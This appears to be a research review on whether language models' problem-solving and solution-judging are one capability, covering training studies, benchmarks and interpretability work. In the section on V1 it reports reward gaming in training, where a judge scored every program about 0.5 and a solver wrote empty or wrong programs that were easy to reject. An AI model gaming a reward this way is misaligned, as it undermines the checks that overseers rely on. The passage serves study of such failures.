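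At 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the judging objective dominates when both skills share an update, although they argue that the solving objective does. The mixed model's scores look much more like those of the judging-only model, which scored 59.7% on AMC and 11.7% on the 2025 AIME and also beat the solving-only model on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The judging-only model wrote far shorter chains. If mixing also shortened the chains, that could explain why accuracy fell on the hardest unfamiliar problems, but Chen and colleagues report no chain lengths in their comparison of schedules.

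The alternating model scored 17.7% on the 2025 AIME, slightly below the solving-only model, and scored higher than that model on the five other sets. Returning regularly to solving may restore the long chains of reasoning that judging practice discourages. The judging-first model reached only 12.5% on the 2025 AIME, so its 600 steps of solving were apparently not enough to restore them.

The results for the smaller models give less reason to combine the skills. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5% after training on judging alone, slightly better than it did under any of the schedules. The differences between schedules are also small enough that another random seed could change their order. The comparison measures solving, so it does not show whether alternating also produces the best judge.

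Pan and colleagues combine the skills even more closely than mixing does, by having the model write a solution and a verdict in one text. They also periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty no longer holds the policy close to where it started. They prove that the expected reward cannot exceed the divergence from the reference model plus a constant, so a policy that has stopped moving away from a fixed reference has limited room to improve. Resetting the reference could improve solving even without judging, so a better result for the whole method would not show that the verdicts caused it.

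### Comparing solutions in pairs

In the methods above, the judge assesses one solution at a time. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model compare two of its own solutions to the same problem and score each from 1 to 10.

Comparing solutions in pairs can be easier than scoring them separately because the judge does not need a consistent standard for what deserves an 8 or a 10. When a model scores solutions separately, it may give nearly all of them the top score. In one programming problem in *V1*, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10. It then chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the solutions in pairs, it distinguished the slow method from a faster one and chose a correct solution.

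A second solution also helps the judge locate errors. If one solution to the problem about Beth's cookies divides 48 by 16 and the other divides 96 by 16, the judge only has to work out how many cookies there are. This advantage disappears when both solutions make the same mistake. Comparison can also introduce bias. When comparing two repairs to the Django web framework, the model preferred an elaborate change across two files to a simple one that worked, perhaps because the elaborate change looked more thorough.

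Comparing all 16 solutions with each other would take 120 judgements. The paper's procedure uses at most 48. It compares each solution at least twice, then concentrates on pairs with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. With 64 model calls for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45% accuracy on programming problems, compared with 33% when it graded solutions separately. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 10 points higher with pairwise comparison than with separate grading. Neither result involved additional training.

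*V1* then trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them. An outcome check rewards the programs. For judging, the model's scores become numbers v between 0 and 1, and the reward for a pair is

r = ½ Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

where y is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over both programs. If the judge scores the right program 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3, it earns only 0.45, because 0.3 is too far from 0 to count.

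Without this cutoff, the judge learned to score every program about 0.5, and the model's ability to solve problems collapsed too. A score of 0.5 received a reward of 0.5 whether the program was right or wrong. On average, that is no better than committing to the likelier verdict, but it is just as good when both verdicts are equally likely.

Pairs of two wrong programs caused another failure, in which the solver began to write empty or obviously wrong programs that the judge could easily reject. The solver received no reward for such programs, so the judging reward probably influenced it through the weights that solving and judging share. Singh and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one right program. A problem provides no judging practice if all the solver's programs for it are wrong.

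The solving-only and combined runs used the same number of samples per problem: eight programs for the solving-only run, and four programs plus four comparisons for the combined run. The combined run still produced the better solver. Its single-attempt accuracy was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, which contains competition problems. When both models also used pairwise judging to choose among 16 programs, the combined model scored 3.6, 1.9 and 8.9 points higher on the same benchmarks, in that order.

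Training a model to judge programs in pairs also worked better than training it to grade each one separately. When each model chose among its own programs using the method it had learned, the one trained on pairs was about 7 points more accurate on all three sets. These experiments trained on code only. The conference version of *V1* also covers mathematics and tasks without a checkable answer, and reports that the training adds 3.8 to 10 points when the model chooses among several attempts. Earlier, in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained one model to reason and judge, and reported an improvement of more than 20% on MATH with parallel sampling. In both papers, these gains combine better solving with better selection.

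### What improves the solver

One of Liu and colleagues' ablations tests whether solving improves because judging does. If so, making the model worse at judging should also make it worse at solving. They replaced the fresh solutions in the judging prompts with old ones, written by a model that had finished training on solving alone, and kept the amount of judging practice the same. Judging accuracy dropped significantly, but solving accuracy stayed about the same.

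They also varied the amount of judging practice, from none to an amount equal to the solving practice. Judging accuracy kept rising with more practice, while solving accuracy rose, fell slightly and then rose again. Together, these results suggest that the small improvement in solving does not depend on how accurate the judge becomes. But solving improved by only about a point, so the experiments could easily have missed a weak connection.

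*V1* includes a similar test with old solutions from the untrained model. Singh and colleagues report that using fresh solutions instead improved final accuracy by 4.2 to 6.1 points. But the models chose among 16 programs in this test, so a better judge would have raised accuracy even if the solver had stayed the same. Reporting the accuracy of a single attempt would separate gains in solving from gains in judging.

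Extra computation is a less likely explanation. In *V1*, the solving-only run had as many samples as the joint run and twice as many solutions, and training it for longer with fewer samples per problem did not help. Chen and colleagues' alternating run also had no more training steps than their solving-only run. Liu and colleagues, however, added critiques to a full batch of solutions, so their policy trained on 12.5% more texts than the comparison policy.

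A second task might also act as regularisation, keeping the policy from specialising too much in what the solving task rewards. The best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation comes from the run in *V1* that graded programs separately. It used the same number of programs and verdicts as the pairwise run, but its single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests was about 6 points lower. Any second task would presumably have some regularising effect, so the kind of judging seems to matter. However, separate grading may have hindered the solver, since that form of training was unstable without the cutoff.

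Chain length may also explain part of the improvement. The *V1* models wrote longer chains after training, and the solving-only model reached the length limit especially often. The evaluation then made it finish quickly with the reasoning it had so far. If practice at judging keeps chains shorter, as it did for Chen and colleagues, a model could solve more problems because it finishes more of its chains. Comparing the models only on problems where neither reached the limit would give a first indication of whether this happened, although those problems would tend to be easier.

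A more direct test would be a run with random rewards for verdicts, a control that Chen and colleagues' single-skill experiment also lacked. If solving improved as much as with real rewards, the benefit would come from the judging prompts or from regularisation. None of these studies reports such a run.

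## Are better solvers better judges?

Researchers can also compare existing models without training them. If solving and judging were one capability, the models that solve the most problems should also be the best judges. They usually give the highest share of correct verdicts, but that share also depends on the solutions being judged.

### A more accurate judge can be less useful

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems. When it judges its own solutions, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted solutions are right. A stronger model solves 90% of the problems. It accepts 95% of its right solutions and, like the weaker model, 60% of its wrong ones, so 93% of its accepted solutions are right.

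| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Verdicts that are right | 70% | 89.5% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 69.2% | 93.4% |
| Gain from filtering | 9.2 points | 3.4 points |

The stronger model gives the right verdict far more often, although it misses the same share of its own errors as the weaker model. If it approved everything, 90% of its verdicts would be right, slightly more than now, but filtering by those verdicts would remove no errors.

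Lu and colleagues therefore compare judges by the last row of the table, which they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − solver's accuracy

This is the generation-verification gap for a judge that filters solutions, except that the solver and the judge can be different models. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept writing solutions until the judge accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested the estimate on all 144 pairings of 12 models. The measured improvement followed the estimate more closely when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

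Verifier gain has two limitations. It can't exceed the solver's error rate, so it could be at most 10 points for the stronger model and 40 for the weaker one. It can also be high just because the judge recognises hard problems. If a solver always succeeds on the easy half of a test and never on the hard half, a judge that accepts every solution to the easy problems and rejects the rest has a verifier gain of 50 points, but more attempts would not raise the solver's accuracy.

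### Strong models gain little from judging themselves

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Each model judged solutions from itself, from other models in its family (such as Qwen3) and from models in other families.

Better solvers judged solutions more accurately. But verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, and better solvers gained no more from judging themselves than weaker ones did. Better solvers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions than weaker solvers did when the solutions were their own or came from their own model family, but a slightly smaller share when they came from other families.

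Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Qwen base models with versions that Qwen's developers had trained further, partly with GRPO. The further training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3. The trained models rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their wrong ones. They gained less from judging themselves but became much more useful as judges of models from other families. This stage of training covers much besides solving, so the comparison does not show which part of it improved their judging.

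One possible explanation is that the stronger models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Such checking would reduce the gain. The weaker model in the table, for example, catches 40% of its wrong solutions. If it ran this check while solving and corrected every error it caught, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 76%. The check would accept all the remaining errors, so repeating it would find nothing.

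A small gain from self-judging is therefore weak evidence that a model judges badly, since it may have already used its judging ability while solving the problem. This explanation might also reconcile the result with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, since they studied older base models, which probably checked their work less on their own. However, writing "wait" does not guarantee a useful check, and the model families differ in many other ways. Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning, so researchers could test the explanation by having the same judge assess both sets of solutions and checking whether the gain is larger without long reasoning.

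Gains were also larger on mathematics, sudoku and logic problems than on questions of fact. They were small on matrix multiplication too, where Lu and colleagues see no way to check an answer as quickly as a sudoku grid. Multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector is a quick test, but a model has to use it without being told to.

### Favouritism or better-hidden errors?

Lu and colleagues conclude that models favour solutions resembling their own. But when a strong model judges its own solutions, it is also judging a strong solver, whose errors may be hard for any judge to spot, whereas the solutions it judges from other families come from both weak and strong models.

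Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how a solver's strength affects how often judges catch its mistakes. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To keep problem difficulty from distorting the comparison, they looked only at problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

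In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, weak solvers tended to contradict themselves, which made their errors easy to notice. Strong solvers would make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A solution to the problem about Beth's cookies makes this kind of error if it counts each batch as one dozen and then correctly divides 48 by 16.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models judge the steps of difficult mathematics solutions. Two strong judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors seem to be unusually hard to find. Gemini's low catch rate on its own solutions is therefore not clear evidence that it favours them. Better evidence is that it accepted 92.9% of the correct work in its own solutions but only 85.1% in GPT-5's, though this gap could partly reflect how clearly each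 model writes.

Lu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't involve self-judging. They converted solutions into numerical vectors to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, judges accepted more wrong solutions from solvers that resembled them, and the gain was smaller. Strong models may resemble each other because they are strong, so this does not rule out the other explanation, that strong solvers' errors are harder to find. Both explanations probably hold to some degree. Choosing a judge from another family addresses the bias, but it doesn't make a strong solver's errors easier to find.

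### On hard problems, solving skill stops helping

Zhou and colleagues measure judging by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions a judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. This average does not depend on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The two models in the table, whose verdicts were right 70% and 89.5% of the time, have balanced accuracies of 65% and 67.5%.

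Across all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with solving ability. That alone says little for models of such different sizes. The relationship at each level of difficulty is more informative. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by the average success rate of all their models:

| Average success rate | How judging varied with the judge's own solving |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, it improved slightly and then levelled off at about 65%; in the other domains, it hardly changed |
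| 40–50% (medium) | It rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | It rose steadily until the judge solved about 90% of the problems, then much faster |

The results on hard mathematics problems are the best evidence here that judging and reasoning are not one capability. Among models that could solve more than about 10% to 20% of these problems, better solvers were not clearly better judges. Some of the better solvers could evidently produce correct solutions that they would not reliably have recognised as correct in another model's work.

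How judges work may explain part of this. They accepted more of the right solutions on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not change consistently with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that judges often solve the problem again and compare answers. On a hard problem, their own answer is likely to be wrong, which makes them reject right solutions but rarely makes them accept wrong ones.

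But solving the problem again cannot explain why judges accept a strong solver's errors so often. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. If it judged by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, it would have to reach the same wrong answer in 83% of those cases. It more likely follows the solution it is reading and makes the same mistake.

These results also affect which judge is worth paying for. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, it caught more of the smaller model's errors, so the difference fell to 2.5 points. With strong solvers, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

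### Do the skills go together on single questions?

Two models can have the same average scores for solving and judging even if one judges well on the same problems it solves well, while the other is good at solving algebra problems and judging geometry ones. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked for a connection between solving and judging on individual questions. Eleven models, including Llama 3.1 405B and several versions of Gemini, judged answers by three weaker models on 21 tasks.

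Across whole datasets, better solvers were again better judges. The judges also did much better on questions they answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8 on those questions and 32.7 on the rest. The score combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

Much of this difference reflects how easy the questions are rather than judging skill. A question that the judge can answer is usually easier for the other model too, so the answer to be judged is more often right. All eleven judges were biased towards approval: the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. A judge with this bias does well on easy questions without examining the answers closely.

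Lin and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge can answer it correctly, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it is judging is right. Writing r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the correlation between G and J after removing the linear effect of A is

r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

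If the correlations were 0.45 between G and J, 0.40 between G and A, and 0.50 between J and A, the partial correlation between G and J, controlling for A, would be 0.31. About a third of the apparent connection between G and J would come from the answers being judged.

Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations, one for each of the eleven models on each of three datasets. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They conclude that judging is largely independent of solving.

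That conclusion is too strong, because correlations between 0.2 and 0.3 can reflect a fairly close connection. Correlations between yes-or-no outcomes are often low even when the connection is as close as it can be. For example, if a judge can answer 70% of the questions and accepts 95% of the right answers it sees, the correlation between solving and judging for those answers would be only 0.35 even if it made all its mistakes on questions it could not answer.

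In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues showed each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. Showing a judge its own answer ties the verdict to that answer almost by design, so the rise is poor evidence of a shared skill. But the size of the rise suggests that the judges had often not relied on their own answers before. A wrong reference can make a judge reject a right answer, and on MMLU-Pro the reference improved the verdicts only of models that could answer more than half of the questions.

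Zhang, Fu and Jin found what looks like a much closer connection. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) used 800 problems from ProcessBench, the collection of solutions in which experts had marked the earliest error. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each solved the problems and, separately, looked for the first faulty step in the solution provided, or declared it free of errors. This is how often they got that second task right:

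| Model and problem set | Problems it solved | Problems it did not solve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 48.6% | 6.6% | 42.0 points |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 50.2% | 16.1% | 34.1 points |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% | 38.4 points |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% | 45.9 points |

The bias towards approval affects these figures too. On MATH, GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the error-free solutions but only 7.4% of the faulty ones, so its score on any group of problems depends mainly on how many solutions are error-free. If 79% of the solutions were error-free for problems it solved and 22% for the rest, those shares alone would produce the entire 46-point difference, even if solving and judging were unconnected. The real shares may be closer together, but the comparison needs to account for them, as Lin and colleagues' analysis did.

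The scoring is also doubtful. In one problem, GPT-4 correctly objected to a false statement about the signs of sine and cosine, but called it step 3 while the annotators had called it step 2. The benchmark numbers steps from zero. If the models often counted from one, many correct diagnoses would have been marked wrong, which could explain why the results on faulty solutions are so low. The solving scores on MATH look wrong too. Both models scored about 30%, while Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 55% of its MATH problems.

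Zhang, Fu and Jin also describe two problems that GPT-4 failed to solve, though it correctly judged a solution to each. They take this as a sign that judging draws on abilities beyond solving. But both solutions were free of errors, so GPT-4 could have judged them correctly by approving solutions by default.

### When judging is worse than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that on multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps, models often judge less accurately than they solve the same tasks. This is unexpected, because a model that judges by solving the problem again and comparing answers should be right at least as often as when it solves, provided that it can tell whether two answers are the same.

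The comparison is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions because matching two answers is trivial. If a model judges these less accurately than it answers them, it must be failing to use an ability it has. The paper reports that judges accept right solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and that they overlook small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit criteria made the verdicts more accurate, so part of the problem seems to be that models don't identify the right criteria on their own.

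Judging can also mean choosing among several solutions. The earlier *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a right one. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* repeated this kind of test with newer models on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked one. At least one of the eight was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one for only 41.9%.

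The model had a right solution to 47 problems and chose it for 36. Jain calls the difference a cliff, but the comparison is with a perfect judge. By Jain's figures, the model's choices achieved 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt. This implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time and that letting the model choose raised its accuracy by about seven points.

Jain also argues that the cliff widens as models get better at solving, because the stronger of two solvers had the larger gap, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The results with outside judges are just as tentative, since a stronger judge from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems) and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 (two problems). GPT-5.4-mini's scores are also low for a recent model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. GPT-5.4-mini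 may have been limited to short reasoning, in which case longer reasoning could change both its solving and its choices.

### Judging research proposals

All these studies compare the verdicts with right answers or marked errors. Many decisions, such as which research to pursue, have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

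Such preferences can serve as labels only if other researchers share them. Before the discussions, researchers outside the pair agreed with a preference 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

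The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored from about 41% up to levels still consistent with chance, though these two are among the strongest models on general agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to tell whether better solvers tend to score higher on this benchmark. The results do show that models can be excellent at tasks with checkable results and still predict these preferences poorly.

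Some of the failures occurred because the models often chose proposals based on how well they answered their motivating questions, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, compared with the nine expected from guessing, which suggests that it was applying the wrong criterion. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average.

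More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It did not consistently help the other models. The researchers spent about ten minutes judging each proposal, including discussion, so a model might disagree with a label because it detected something they had missed. Only carrying out the proposals would show whose judgement was better.

Models do much better when their research decisions have measurable results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could abandon a poor idea after one disappointing experiment,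 whereas the models in TASTE had to choose between proposals without seeing any results.

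## Do solving and judging use the same computations inside the model?

Researchers look inside a model while it solves problems and judges solutions, because test scores can't show whether the two tasks use the same computations. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

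A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Researchers train it on hidden states from many solutions, each labeled right or wrong, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new solutions, the hidden states contain information about correctness, but the model may never use it. Ablation, or switching a component off, tests whether the model needs that component. The two methods can give different results. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many attention heads encode whether an attempt is correct, but very few carry that information into the output.

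If solving and judging share a computation, switching off the same component should damage both, and do more damage than switching off random components.

### Signals of correctness while solving

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece. The probes mostly scored above 0.7 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.83 on GSM8K, but 0.63 on logic puzzles. Even a probe trained on the puzzles scored only 0.67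 on them.

The models did not fully use this signal. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe gave an answer a 90% chance of being right, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. Without this stopping rule, the model kept reasoning after its hidden states already indicated a right answer. The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a comparable model not trained on long chains of reasoning. However, each probe was applied to its own model's solutions, so the two probes' tasks were not equally difficult.

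A probe can also score well just by recognising hard problems. Yuan, Su and colleagues tested for this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Their probe scored 0.95 on 200 new problems with Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.72 to 0.85 with four other models. They then sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In three ordinary models, the probe rated the wrong attempts as clearly more likely to be wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, it rated right and wrong attempts almost the same, and in the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it rated the right attempts as slightly more likely to be wrong.

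Each of these comparisons used only 13 to 24 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, but much of the signal still seems to depend on the problem rather than the particular attempt. The probe also helped little in choosing among 12 attempts at a problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choices and 75% for a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly worse than random.

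Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is a readout that plays no part in the reasoning, because they could not use it to improve the model's answers. Their most drastic attempt, blending in hidden states from a correct solution, made the output incoherent. This shows that the intervention was destructive, which doesn't establish whether the model uses the signal. A gentler intervention, subtracting the direction found by the probe, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems with mixed results. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, so it remains unclear whether the signal plays a part in the reasoning.

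### Switching off the check

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used ablation on a Qwen2.5-3B model trained only on the puzzle CountDown, with rewards for correct answers and the prescribed format. In CountDown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The trained model writes one attempt after another and labels each one, so 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 gets "not 28" and 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 gets "this works".

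A probe could usually detect with more than 90% accuracy whether an attempt had succeeded. To find the components responsible for the check, Lee and colleagues selected the 33 of the model's 576 attention heads that directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number. They switched these heads off in 300 cases where the model had originally found and confirmed a solution. With the heads off, the model almost always failed to confirm the solution and kept searching. Switching off just three of the heads had nearly the same effect. As controls, they used random sets of 33 and three heads.

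Without these heads, the model still wrote correct solutions but labelled them as failures. The heads are therefore necessary for the check but not for the arithmetic, although they may help the model choose which combination to try next. The separation is clear, but the check is unusually simple because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. To judge an answer to the problem about Beth's cookies, it would first have to count the cookies. If judges often solve the problem again and compare answers, these heads correspond to the comparison.

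Larger reasoning models seem to spread the check across more attention heads. When Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of the 1,920 heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model usually called a right solution wrong at first and then corrected itself.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* examines judging more broadly, in tasks such as rating grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the quality of answers. The paper identifies a group of components that several judging tasks share, which it calls the Latent Evaluator. Cutting the connections in this group made judging collapse. The paper also removed the components and tested the models on other subjects. Of these, abstract algebra is the closest to solving mathematics problems:

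| Model | Components removed | Algebra, intact model | Algebra, evaluator removed | Algebra, random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 56% | 25% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 35% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 47% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 47% | 47% | 45% |

In the two largest models, removing components important for judging barely reduced algebra accuracy, which suggests that judging and solving are at least partly separate. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among four options. Judging and solving may share more components in these models, but removing random components from Qwen2.5-7B did even more damage. These experiments did not test solving with a long written chain of reasoning, where the overlap could be different.

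### One direction that affects both skills

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of a shared component in larger reasoning models. They planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the reasoning chains of Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, the chain carried the error through to a result of $20, but the model still gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, the R1 models silently recovered in this way in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%.

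The models also recovered on newly written problems, so they had not simply memorised the answers. Phan and colleagues still found silent recoveries when they hid the question, so the models did not always recover by solving the problem again from the question. But the models were much worse at recovering from their own errors. When the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning went wrong on GSM8K, its final answer was right only about one time in nine.

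Phan and colleagues computed the average difference between the models' hidden states in silent recoveries and in ordinary correct answers. They then added this direction to the hidden states while the models checked other solutions for errors. On ProcessBench, this raised the share of faulty solutions in which the models found the error by about five percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered the share. The same direction affected solving. When Qwen3-4B's reasoning chains contained planted errors, adding the direction raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

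A direction taken from solving therefore also affects judging, perhaps by making the model more inclined to object. The words most closely associated with the direction include "Nope", "Wait" and "however", and adding it made Qwen3-4B wrongly reject more error-free solutions. Any push towards rejection would help a judge that approves too much catch more errors. The effect on ordinary problems was small and uneven, with the 14-billion-parameter model gaining 1.4 points on MATH-500 and losing 1.0 on GSM8K. The two skills seem to share a response to errors here, rather than a general ability to solve problems.

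### Written checks that change nothing

Reasoning models often write checks into their chains of thought, but these do not always affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that models wrote after settling on an answer, in 314 chains. The answer never changed during these steps, and in 90.1% of them its probability moved by less than 0.001. The paper concludes that the models were not really checking, but a real check that confirms a right answer would also leave it unchanged. A better test is to introduce an error before the check and see whether the model corrects it.

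Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this as part of a score for individual steps. Yu and colleagues' causal importance, by comparison, measures whether the answer depends on the chain as a whole. The step score is

score = ½(|N| + |S|)

N is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when the researchers slightly alter the numbers in the step. S is the same change when they have also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps. For example, suppose a chain about Beth's cookies ends with the check 16 × 6 = 96. If altering only the check lowers the probability of the answer 6 from 98.0% to 97.8%, N is 0.002. If altering the check lowers it from 31.0% to 30.4% when the earlier numbers are altered too, S is 0.006. The score is their average, 0.004.

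Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of at most 0.005 decorative. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the chain contained a correct check after the altered numbers, but the model did not use it and gave the wrong answer.

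The researchers could also make a model use a check it had ignored. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added this difference to the hidden states at that check. The model then sometimes followed the check and corrected the earlier error, so it had already been able to use the check.

### Holding a signal and reporting it

A model can also have information about correctness and fail to report it when asked. Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to rate its confidence in its solutions from 1 to 5, and it gave correct solutions an average of 4.87 and wrong ones 4.55. When used to rank solutions, these ratings scored 0.67, the probability the model assigned to its answer being true scored 0.72, and the probe scored 0.95.

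Some of this gap comes from the probe's training on labelled solutions. A method that looks for a signal in the same hidden states without labels scored only 0.72, no better than asking the model. But labelled solutions to just 20 problems were enough for the probe to reach about 0.95, so it probably learned to find a signal the model already had rather than learning to judge mathematics itself.

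A model can form a sound judgement and still give the wrong verdict, because later components have to turn the judgement into words. In one case from *Judge Circuits*, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper also reports an experiment that copied the Latent Evaluator's activity from a prompt with a top rating into one where the model would have answered "No". When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this reversed 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts but fewer than 5% in each of the other four models. The paper's explanation is that the later components in those four models did not pass the judgement on, but the judgement may also take a different form in each prompt.

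A judge may also fail to look up what the solver found. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models questions with passages containing the answers, then had each model judge its own answers. On three of four question sets, the models answered more accurately than they judged, so approving every answer would have been more accurate than their verdicts. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

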